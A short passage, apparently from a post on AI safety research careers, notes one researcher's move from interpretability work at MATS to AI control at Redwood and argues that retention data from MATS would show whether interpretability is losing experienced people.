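Cody Rushing co-wrote a paper on an attention head in GPT-2 while working with Nanda at MATS, and later went to Redwood to work full time on AI control. Nanda thought the move was great. MATS has also reduced interpretability's share of its projects, as planned.

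These moves fit the view that interpretability is crowded relative to other safety work. Experienced researchers who leave give up some of their skill, so they presumably expect the new work to be a good deal more valuable or enjoyable. But a few known cases can't show whether interpretability is losing experienced people on net. MATS could help answer that by publishing how many of its interpretability fellows still work in the field three years later, and how many fellows from other streams have moved into it.
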